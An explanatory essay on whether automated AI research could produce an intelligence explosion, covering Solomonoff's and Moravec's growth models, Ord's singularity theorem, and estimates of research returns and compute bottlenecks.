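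In AI research, *k* could also rise. In Fermi's pile, the layers and the cadmium set *k*, and the number of neutrons in flight made almost no difference to it. But better AI may strengthen the loop that produced it, because each improvement might let AI systems take over work that previously had to wait for people. Human researchers could then push *k* towards 1 just by continuing to improve their systems, without anyone deciding to do the equivalent of pulling out the rod.

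A fire is a closer comparison in this respect. Its heat lights the next piece of wood, so a small flame may go out where a bigger one would spread. If AI research works like this, the threshold does depend on ability, as long as computing power and everything else stay the same. But the threshold need not be near human ability, and it would differ between laboratories.

The nearest counterparts to uranium are computing power and data. The IAEA describes critical size as the quantity of uranium that a chain reaction needs under given conditions. In Chicago, those conditions included the purity and arrangement of the materials. Fermi thought that obtaining pure enough graphite and uranium was probably the project's greatest difficulty, and because he had only about six tons of uranium metal, he planned to put his best materials near the centre. A laboratory that organises its research well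 might similarly reach the threshold for an intelligence explosion with fewer computers than a rival.

Adding computers does not always have the same effect as adding uranium, however. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reviews the equations that economists use for fully automated research. In these, additional computing power speeds up progress but does not affect whether it accelerates. More computing power would affect *k* if AI researchers were short of computers for their experiments, since more capable researchers achieve little while they wait. Fermi's pile produced very little power in its first run and used up a negligible amount of uranium, but AI developers may exhaust the useful data in a field, which would lower *k*.

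### A community that improves itself

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall uses the scientific community as an example of a system that keeps learning without stalling. He argues that people look for self-improvement in the wrong place, and that the stock of knowledge improves itself, with scientists as the medium in which it grows. An individual scientist's IQ is generally stable over a lifetime, and the average IQ of scientists may even have fallen since Galileo's day, because there are so many more of them. But each new instrument or method spreads and improves the work of many scientists.

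In the chain reaction model, *k* is a property of the community, as it would be in the laboratory with a hundred thousand copies of one competent program. Hall imagines 100,000 linked machines, each equivalent to a very able person but running a hundred times faster than a biological human. He would call the whole a "hyperhuman intellect", but he thinks those people could have understood anything it understood, given enough centuries.

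Hall allows that there may be a minimum intelligence "to get into the game at all". He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines that build other machines have a critical size, above which each can produce others more complex than itself and below which their products degenerate. Von Neumann's threshold is a property of the individual machine, so one could in principle test a single machine for it. A machine might need a certain level of ability to contribute to research at all, and a community of such machines might still have a *k* below 1. Since ordinary scientists contribute to research, the minimum cannot be above the human level.

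Hall goes further and predicts that AI will speed up progress without changing its course. His argument does not support this. Scientists cannot use their discoveries to raise their own intelligence by much, but AI systems that do AI research study what makes systems like themselves capable. A community of these systems could begin with members of ordinary ability and later replace them with better ones.

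Another difference is that a discovery in physics does not quickly produce more physicists, whereas a discovery that makes AI more efficient may let the same computers run more AI researchers at once. Ord explains that in one standard model of economic growth, with a constant population and ideas that get harder to find, technology cannot keep growing even exponentially. Four centuries of science without a runaway explosion are therefore weak evidence that *k* would stay below 1 in a community of machines.

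### How little anyone can calculate

A chain reaction shows that a process can have a sharp threshold without any of its parts changing, so the existence of a threshold doesn't imply that an explosion must start at human intelligence. The analogy doesn't provide an estimate of *k* for AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the returns on using intelligence to increase intelligence as a set of open questions, which he thinks have received little attention relative to their importance.

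Fermi knew what a neutron could do, could measure its effects after every new layer, and predicted the critical point to within about a layer. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* concedes that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. It warns that uncertainty about the threshold does not guarantee that the threshold is far away. This is true, but nor does the uncertainty guarantee that the threshold is near or that *k* would stay above 1 for long.

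## Solomonoff's 1985 model: faster researchers, not cleverer ones

An intelligence explosion can occur because each round of AI research brings a bigger gain, or because the rounds get shorter. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes an explosion of the second kind, in which the researchers need not become more skilled. Artificial computer scientists make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them, and the larger community makes computing cheaper still.

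Ord tells a simpler version of the story, in which the researchers get faster instead of more numerous. Suppose human chip designers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems of the same skill then take over all their work. These systems run on the chips they design, so once speed has doubled, they think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The total time in years is *T* = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …. The terms after the first add up to half the total, so *T* = 2 + *T*/2, which gives *T* = 4.

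The systems complete their tenth doubling about 34 hours before the end of the fourth year, and their twentieth two minutes before it. After ten doublings, each system does in a day what would have taken it nearly three years at the start, but it can solve only problems that it could already have solved given enough time.

This can happen even if the problems get harder. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, which means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the last. At that rate, the first four doublings take 2, 1.14, 0.65 and 0.37 years, and the whole infinite series takes about 4.7 years instead of 4. The delay is small because each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers. But this calculation counts only researchers' time. Moore's law, the long run of regular doublings in computing power, has also required growing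 amounts of capital, as Ord points out, and researchers who think faster cannot build factories faster to the same degree.

### What Solomonoff expected

Solomonoff set out seven milestones, with rough dates for most of them.

| Milestone | What it consists of | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting that launched modern AI research | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
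| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in certain fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
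| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F, on modest spending |

A Milestone E machine is about as good as a person, but only in the fields its makers designed it for, presumably mathematics, science and industry. Once the first one has gone through its expensive training, copies are cheap to make. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative people were responsible for progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them.

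He also expected machines to help improve themselves some years before they reached human level. He called this a critical point but did not predict runaway growth from it. Early attempts at self-improvement were discouraging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for itself.

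Solomonoff described the feedback with two equations. In them, *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial scientists.

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*

Under the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and under the second, computing costs fall faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff chose 0.173 so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the pace in 1985. A community twice as large would halve it every two years.

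For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much capacity as the whole human community has, and the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. In the 11-year case, the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size only about a year later, and becomes infinite some six weeks after that.

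Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He remarked that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold, which was his Milestone G. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. If prices kept falling at the usual rate, ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars by 2025, and spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in about 2036. This assumes that somebody had written the programs by then and that engineers would keep inventing radically new kinds of hardware, as they had in moving from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

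He added in an afterthought that a machine with *n* times the capacity of a person should do much more than *n* times as much science, because two scientists have to explain their ideas in words, whereas the parts of one machine could share everything in full detail. So he expected large machines to be cleverer than people. But he left this advantage out of his equations, and the explosion happens without it. He also left out the duplicated work one would expect from thousands of researchers, which would slow the process.

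### How small a speed-up is enough

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the slowest improvement in computers that would still lead to infinity. He started with a model in which computers produce all new knowledge and each addition to knowledge multiplies their speed. In this model, knowledge and speed become infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. He thought the assumption about speed was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect.

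Yet the singularity also occurred under the much weaker assumption that computing power rises with the square of knowledge, though not when it rises only in proportion to knowledge. Moravec thought the squared relationship could arise if new knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

The table applies the same idea to successive generations of machines, each designing the next. The first generation takes two years, and later ones take less time in proportion to their speed.

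| Speed of the *n*th generation compared with the first | Years taken by the first four generations | Years for 100 generations | Years for an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every time | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | just under 4 | 4 |
| *n*² times as fast | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 | 3.27 | 3.29 |
| *n* times as fast | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | 10.4 | no limit |

If speed doubles with each generation, the hundredth generation is about 600 billion billion billion times as fast as the first. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, the hundredth is only 10,000 times as fast, but the singularity still happens, because infinitely many generations pass in a finite time. If the *n*th generation is just *n* times as fast, a million generations take about 29 years, but infinitely many would take infinitely long, so there is no singularity.

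The threshold is just above this last case. If the *n*th generation were *n*^1.01 times as fast as the first, there would be a singularity, but not for about 200 years.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a similarly fine boundary when he let a quantity's growth rate depend on its size. If *x* grows at the rate *x*(1 + log *x*), its logarithm grows exponentially, so *x* grows much faster than an exponential but stays finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets restores the singularity, with *x* becoming infinite at a finite date.

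### The time it takes to go round the loop

Solomonoff and Moravec used differential equations, in which an improvement speeds up research immediately. Most economists who model automated research do the same. Ord objects that these equations leave out the feedback loop's generation time. He compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to come back, so the noise rises in steps. In AI research the steps may last months or years, because a company has to design and train a system before that system can help build the next one.

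The delay prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose capability starts at 2 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current value. If the growth is continuous, capability becomes infinite after six months. If each generation takes a full year and adds its gain only at the end, capability is 6 after one year, then 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after five years, about 10.7 trillion. It stays finite because only a finite number of generations have finished by any given date, and each has added a finite amount. Bigger gains would not change this, as long as the generation time never falls below some minimum.

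Under the strict definition that Cunningham and colleagues use, an intelligence explosion means infinite capability in finite time. Oddly, a series of machines that are each far cleverer than the last never meets this definition if every generation takes at least a year, but Ord's version of Solomonoff's researchers does, although their skill never changes.

Ord states two conditions in what he calls the singularity theorem. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both hold:

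- **The Zeno condition.** Generation times shrink so quickly that an endless series of them adds up to a finite time. The name refers to Zeno of Elea, the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many steps.
- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains from successive rounds add up to more than any fixed limit. Each gain may be smaller than the last, provided the gains do not shrink too fast.

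The proof has three cases. If only finitely many rounds fit into the time available, capability stays finite. If infinitely many rounds fit but the total gain has a limit, capability never passes that limit. If infinitely many rounds fit and the total gain has no limit, capability passes every finite level. Both conditions are therefore necessary, however easily one of them is met.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*, but there is no singularity. In the other, the *n*th round takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 units, and adds only 1/*n* to capability, but there is a singularity.

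But the theorem is a poor guide to what would matter in practice. If the unit is a year and capability starts at 1, the process without a singularity reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The process with a singularity has gained only about 7.2 after seven years and becomes infinite after about a century. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects literal infinities.

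The more useful result concerns growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote, so the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Such growth cannot occur in the equations economists normally use, where the rate of growth is proportional to a power of capability, because there anything faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. It can occur with other continuous equations, but only within a narrow range. In one example Ord suggests, the number of AI researchers grows at a rate proportional to that number multiplied by its logarithm. The logarithm is there because each researcher benefits slightly from the others' work. The number of zeros in the total then doubles at regular intervals, as ten researchers become a hundred, then ten thousand, then a hundred million.

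Once the loop takes time, Ord expects this in-between growth by default from any process that grows faster than exponentially. He imagines an AI measure that rises by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the percentage keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure will always be finite, although an economist's standard equation would suggest that it reaches infinity in a finite time.

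People also easily confuse generation time with doubling time. If each generation takes a year and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time within each year falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero even though each generation still takes a year.

### When the loop stops getting shorter

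Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the artificial chip designers can never complete a doubling in less than three months, however fast they think. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before, so computers are 16 times as fast after 3.75 years. After that, the designers complete four doublings a year, which makes computers 16 times as fast every year. The table compares this with other minimum times.

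| Shortest possible doubling | Years to become 16 times as fast | Later growth per year | Total gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 8 | 1.4-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 year | 5 | 2-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 16-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 month | 3.75 | 4,096-fold | about 262,000-fold |
| No minimum | 3.75 | none, because infinity comes first | infinite after 4 years |

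With a three-month minimum, growth stops accelerating during the fourth year and becomes exponential, so it fails the strict definition of an intelligence explosion. But each year then brings what used to be eight years of progress, or two years' worth every three months. That fits the looser definition of Chan and colleagues, who require years of advances in months or less, and "explosion" seems a fair name for it if it lasts. With a one-year minimum, progress is only twice as fast as before, and calling it an explosion would be an exaggeration. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

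The minimum time depends on the kind of improvement. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chip makers use to print the most advanced chips, takes decades. Designing better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. A system may need only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act on its own. But Ord expects these quick improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same, because the scaffold contributes only a small part of a system's research ability.

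Training is a likely bottleneck even if no one needs new chips. Davidson (2025), in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how much retraining would slow an explosion driven by better software alone. In his spreadsheet model, if the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions. If the first run lasts 30 days, it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. He described the work as a rough research note. On these figures, training delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it, and ten months is still short by the usual pace of technology.

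Ord also discusses limits on how far capability can rise. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. Our solar system has only one star to supply energy. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what physics allows, and training data lacks much knowledge that people have never put into words. Progress might also stop earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started it. So the first machine's ability could affect where an explosion ends, even if an ordinary machine can begin one.

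In the course Solomonoff considers plausible, progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI does more of the work, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once machines do all the research at their own speed, progress is exponential again but much faster, and it eventually levels off. On this account, the growth rate rises mainly during the handover from people to machines, and it starts rising while people still do some of the research.

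### No agreed measure of intelligence

Intelligence is much harder to measure than speed. Ord observes that many recent models avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, so they really describe a "labour explosion". Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Many test AI systems on a wide range of tasks, but the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that needs vast amounts of data to master a task is less intelligent than its score suggests. Even if researchers agreed on what to test, they would have to decide how much weight to give each ability.

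The weight given to each test affects whether a machine is judged more intelligent than people only when its results are mixed. A machine that beats people on every test scores higher overall whatever the weights. But if a machine is far better at mathematics and worse at learning from a few examples, two careful examiners could weight the same results differently and reach opposite verdicts.

Measuring the pace of progress is harder still, because it requires numbers and not just a ranking. As with chess ratings, whether progress is faster than exponential often depends on the scale. Changing the scale usually doesn't affect whether progress reaches infinity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

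Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right has only reached 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. It measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's test, but it might still be less creative than a person or unable to keep learning from experience.

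Efficiency has the same limitation. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and unlimited computing power might not help much where no such check exists. Ord concludes that even infinite efficiency would not guarantee a system better than people in every area. An explosion in efficiency could therefore run to completion without producing a machine recognisably more intelligent than people.

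He also argues that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period, because later changes in the growth rate could alter the outcome. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for a singularity, but measurements of AI ability are noisy, and near the threshold small errors change the prediction completely. This is less of a problem for the looser kind of explosion. If a company's doubling time shrank from two years to three months, that would be strong evidence of a dramatic acceleration, whatever happened later.

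Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Measuring generation times requires dates, not a scale of intelligence. But outsiders would also need the dates for systems that companies use only internally.

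## The software-only model: many researchers of human level

In Solomonoff's model, artificial scientists multiply because computers get cheaper, and making computers cheaper takes factories as well as ideas. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether an explosion could happen without any new chips. They imagined AI systems taking over all AI research while the stock of computers stays fixed, so only software can improve. Software here means nearly everything except the chips, including training methods, model structure, data and the scaffold.

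The feedback loop has four steps:

1. AI systems do every task in AI research as well as human researchers.
2. Their discoveries make AI software more efficient, so each copy needs less computing power.
3. The same chips can therefore run more copies.
4. The larger workforce makes discoveries faster.

None of the copies has to become smarter, and Eth and Davidson's toy version of the model assumes that none does. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month throughout, and the papers only make researchers more efficient to run. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The table shows two ways the process might continue.

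| | Papers needed for each doubling | Researchers at work | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress explodes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In both cases the research gets harder while the workforce doubles each time. In the first, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, so progress slows. In the second, each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers, so it takes three-quarters as long as the last, and an endless series of doublings would be over in eight months. The boundary between slowing down and speeding up is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

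### The size of the first workforce

A real laboratory would start with far more than one AI researcher, because training a large model takes much more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number rises as models grow because, under the usual rules for training language models, using a hundred times as much computing power for training means each copy needs only about ten times as much to run.

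They expected one such set of computers to support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers by the time of full automation. Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million is in the same range. For comparison, Eth and Davidson estimate that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of any kind.

The number could be far lower at first, because the first systems able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one. Eth and Davidson calculate that, in that case, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts. They expect this handicap to shrink quickly, since the cost of running AI systems at a given level of ability has been falling fast.

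A large workforce could speed up research a great deal even if the feedback loop is weak. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might shorten the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two. That single jump does not determine whether progress keeps accelerating. In one of their examples, AI software doubles in three days at first, but each later doubling takes about 8 per cent longer than the one before. The first year still brings 30 doublings, or about five years' worth of progress at the pace of early 2025. The second year brings a year and a half's worth, and the third about one. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle, since the acceleration does not sustain itself. Even so, the size of the workforce would have produced a first year that comes close to what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion.

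### More copies against harder problems

The toy model has a more general form, which Ord traces to a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *L* is research labour, then

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If it is 0.8, they make them only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, then once efficiency has doubled, the same workforce makes percentage gains at only 66 per cent of its earlier pace.

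While people do the research, *L* grows slowly. After full automation it grows with the software, because the amount of AI labour equals the computing power devoted to research, *C*, multiplied by efficiency. Putting *L* = *CA* into the equation and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

Since *C* is fixed, only *A* can change the growth rate. As efficiency rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. For example, two laboratories that have just automated all their research might both take 12 months to complete the first doubling.

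| λ | β | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | 20.2 |

In the first laboratory, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and in the second 1.15 times as long. After two years, both have roughly four times their original workforce. After ten doublings, each has 1,024 times as many researchers as it began with, but the next doubling takes three months in the first laboratory and four years in the second. Testing one copy from each would not show which laboratory's doublings are getting faster.

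The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to software research. If research labour grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows *r* times as fast, so it doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. The first laboratory has an *r* of 1.33 and the second an *r* of 0.75. In this model *r* is also the loop strength, *k*, because a 1 per cent gain in efficiency lets the laboratory run 1 per cent more researchers, who eventually raise efficiency by a further *r* per cent.

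Ord describes this labour explosion and suggests treating it as something like a lower bound. At every stage the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best plan presumably combines this with running more copies. If copies of fixed ability can set off a runaway process, copies that also improve should do so more easily.

### Estimates of *r*

The estimates of *r* come from human research, because nobody can yet observe research without human researchers. They compare how many times AI software has doubled in efficiency with how many times the cumulative work behind it has doubled. Eth and Davidson rely chiefly on estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho from a 2024 project of the research group Epoch AI, which introduced the project in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between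 2012 and 2022, meaning that training a system to a given standard took half as much computing power after each doubling. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho measured research effort by counting the authors who published in the field.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
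| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, because the last three fields mostly do not use the neural networks behind modern AI. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so a fizzle is possible. They also make a cruder estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. They advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

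They then raise the figures because improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolds, may double *r*, and gains in ability that efficiency does not capture may double it again. Their best guess is that *r* is between about 1 and 4. But their measure counts a gain in ability as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would, so the upper part of the range depends partly on the AI systems becoming cleverer. For an explosion driven by numbers alone, the figures without this adjustment are more relevant, and several are close to 1.

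Newer estimates are similar. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) reports central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for image recognition, trial-and-error learning and language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90 per cent ranges as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill conclude that an explosion is hard to rule out but that the data behind every estimate are poor.

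Chan and colleagues use the average of these estimates to forecast that progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. That average puts λ at 1.40, which is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Ord, like most economists, assumes that λ cannot exceed 1, since extra researchers get in each other's way. If *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 44 months when λ is 0.5. λ therefore has a large effect on how soon anyone would notice progress accelerating, although *r* determines whether it accelerates at all.

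A more serious problem with the historical data is that computing power grew along with the number of AI researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from the added computing power. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. With a fixed stock of computers, its inventors would have gained less from it. The historical *r* is therefore too high for a model in which computing power stays fixed.

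Two other weaknesses could make the estimates too high or too low. Counting authors can leave out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, or include people whose work did not. Most of the estimates also concern the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of copies depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson think the second weakness matters less, because OpenAI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 for running.

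Whatever *r* is now, it must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above the level of human researchers. They estimate that the largest training runs of early 2025 used close to a hundred times as many computations as a human brain performs in its first thirty years, which suggests that AI could learn with far less computation than it now uses. They also point out that the sooner full automation comes, the more likely *r* is to be above 1 when it arrives, so diminishing returns again favour a start near the human level.

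Outsiders are unlikely to settle the matter with published data. Chan and colleagues say a better estimate of *r* would require companies to reveal how they divide their research spending among human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.

### The shortage of chips for experiments

The equation leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments. If every discovery needs a large experiment, a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips will have a very long queue to use them.

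Economists represent this with a formula in which research output depends on both labour and computing power. Davidson explains the objection this way in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* A parameter called ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other, and he considers a value of −0.2. If *K* is computing power and the two inputs have equal weight, the formula is

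output = (½*K*^−0.2 + ½*L*^−0.2)^−5

If *K* and *L* both start at 1 and *K* stays there, ten times as much labour raises output 2.8-fold, a thousand times as much raises it about tenfold, and a million times as much raises it about 24-fold. Even unlimited labour cannot raise output more than 32-fold, which is close to Davidson's figure of about 30.

This ceiling would rule out an explosion in the strict sense, but not necessarily in the looser sense, since research that goes thirty times faster makes two and a half years of progress in a month. But a laboratory would need an enormous workforce to get near the ceiling, and meanwhile the remaining ideas would get harder to find.

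In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily computing power and research staff can replace each other. Their measure was σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, companies that want to do the same amount of research at the lowest cost raise their ratio of computing power to staff by σ per cent. The inputs are good substitutes when σ is above 1, while each is of little use without the other when σ is below 1. A ρ of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.83.

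The table gives their conditions for explosive growth in terms of λ and β and applies them to the laboratory whose doublings took 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β | Progress accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's weight in the formula is larger than β | Progress accelerates only if labour's weight is above 75% |
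| Below 1 | β is negative | Progress does not accelerate for long |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible. They add that if it were true, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. So if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion of the kind they model almost certainly cannot happen, however many researchers the chips can run.

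Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research. They then ran the calculation in two ways.

The first model counts the raw amount of computing power. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used so much more computing power per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. If this model is right, labour and computing power replace each other easily, and an intelligence explosion is possible.

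In the second, the important quantity is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. The companies kept running the experiments anyway, which suggests that staff are a poor replacement for them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

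Neither result settles the question. The second rests on thin data, although it looks decisive. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, and they admit that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Assuming an input is constant makes it hard to learn what a company would do if that input became scarce. The first estimate uses somewhat better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the formula were right.

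### Getting more from each experiment

Eth and Davidson had replied to the chip objection before Whitfill and Wu published. One of their answers is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can support more and more experiments. If researchers learn to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments at that scale. This answer works if small experiments remain informative, but it fails in Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, where a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model. Software that halves the compute needed for an experiment then also halves the compute needed to train the best model. The company trains a better model, which requires larger experiments, so it can run no more of them than before.

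The stronger answer is that researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If small experiments can replace large ones like this, a company can run up to a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage does not change whether growth explodes, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. To make a difference, the advantage would have to keep growing as the AI researchers get better at prediction.

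The researchers' ability matters here. If the number of chips and the researchers' skill both stay fixed, researchers might have to queue to run tests. They could avoid the queue by learning more from each test, but then they would be improving in skill as well as growing in number. They still need not surpass people at the start. Human researchers found the existing methods of prediction, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly find better ones. A large workforce of ordinary ability could do that research and pass on any better method to every copy.

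Eth and Davidson also expect abundant labour to change how a laboratory works. AI researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could turn to work that needs few chips, such as improving the scaffolds and instructions for existing models. The field might even abandon training and go back to designing AI systems by hand. These suggestions are sensible, but nobody knows how much they would help. Historically, the methods that succeeded in AI research have tended to be those that use more computing power. Eth and Davidson reply that computing power was the fastest-growing input in that period, whereas labour would grow fastest after automation.

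### A million ordinary researchers and one brilliant one

The model also assumes that many ordinary researchers can substitute for a brilliant one, and the exponent λ determines how many it takes. Suppose an ordinary researcher produces one unit of progress a year and a brilliant one produces 500. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites evidence that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, so the figure is high but not absurd.

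| λ | Yearly output of a million ordinary researchers | Ordinary researchers needed to match the brilliant one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| 0.8 | about 63,000 | about 2,400 |
| 0.6 | about 4,000 | about 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

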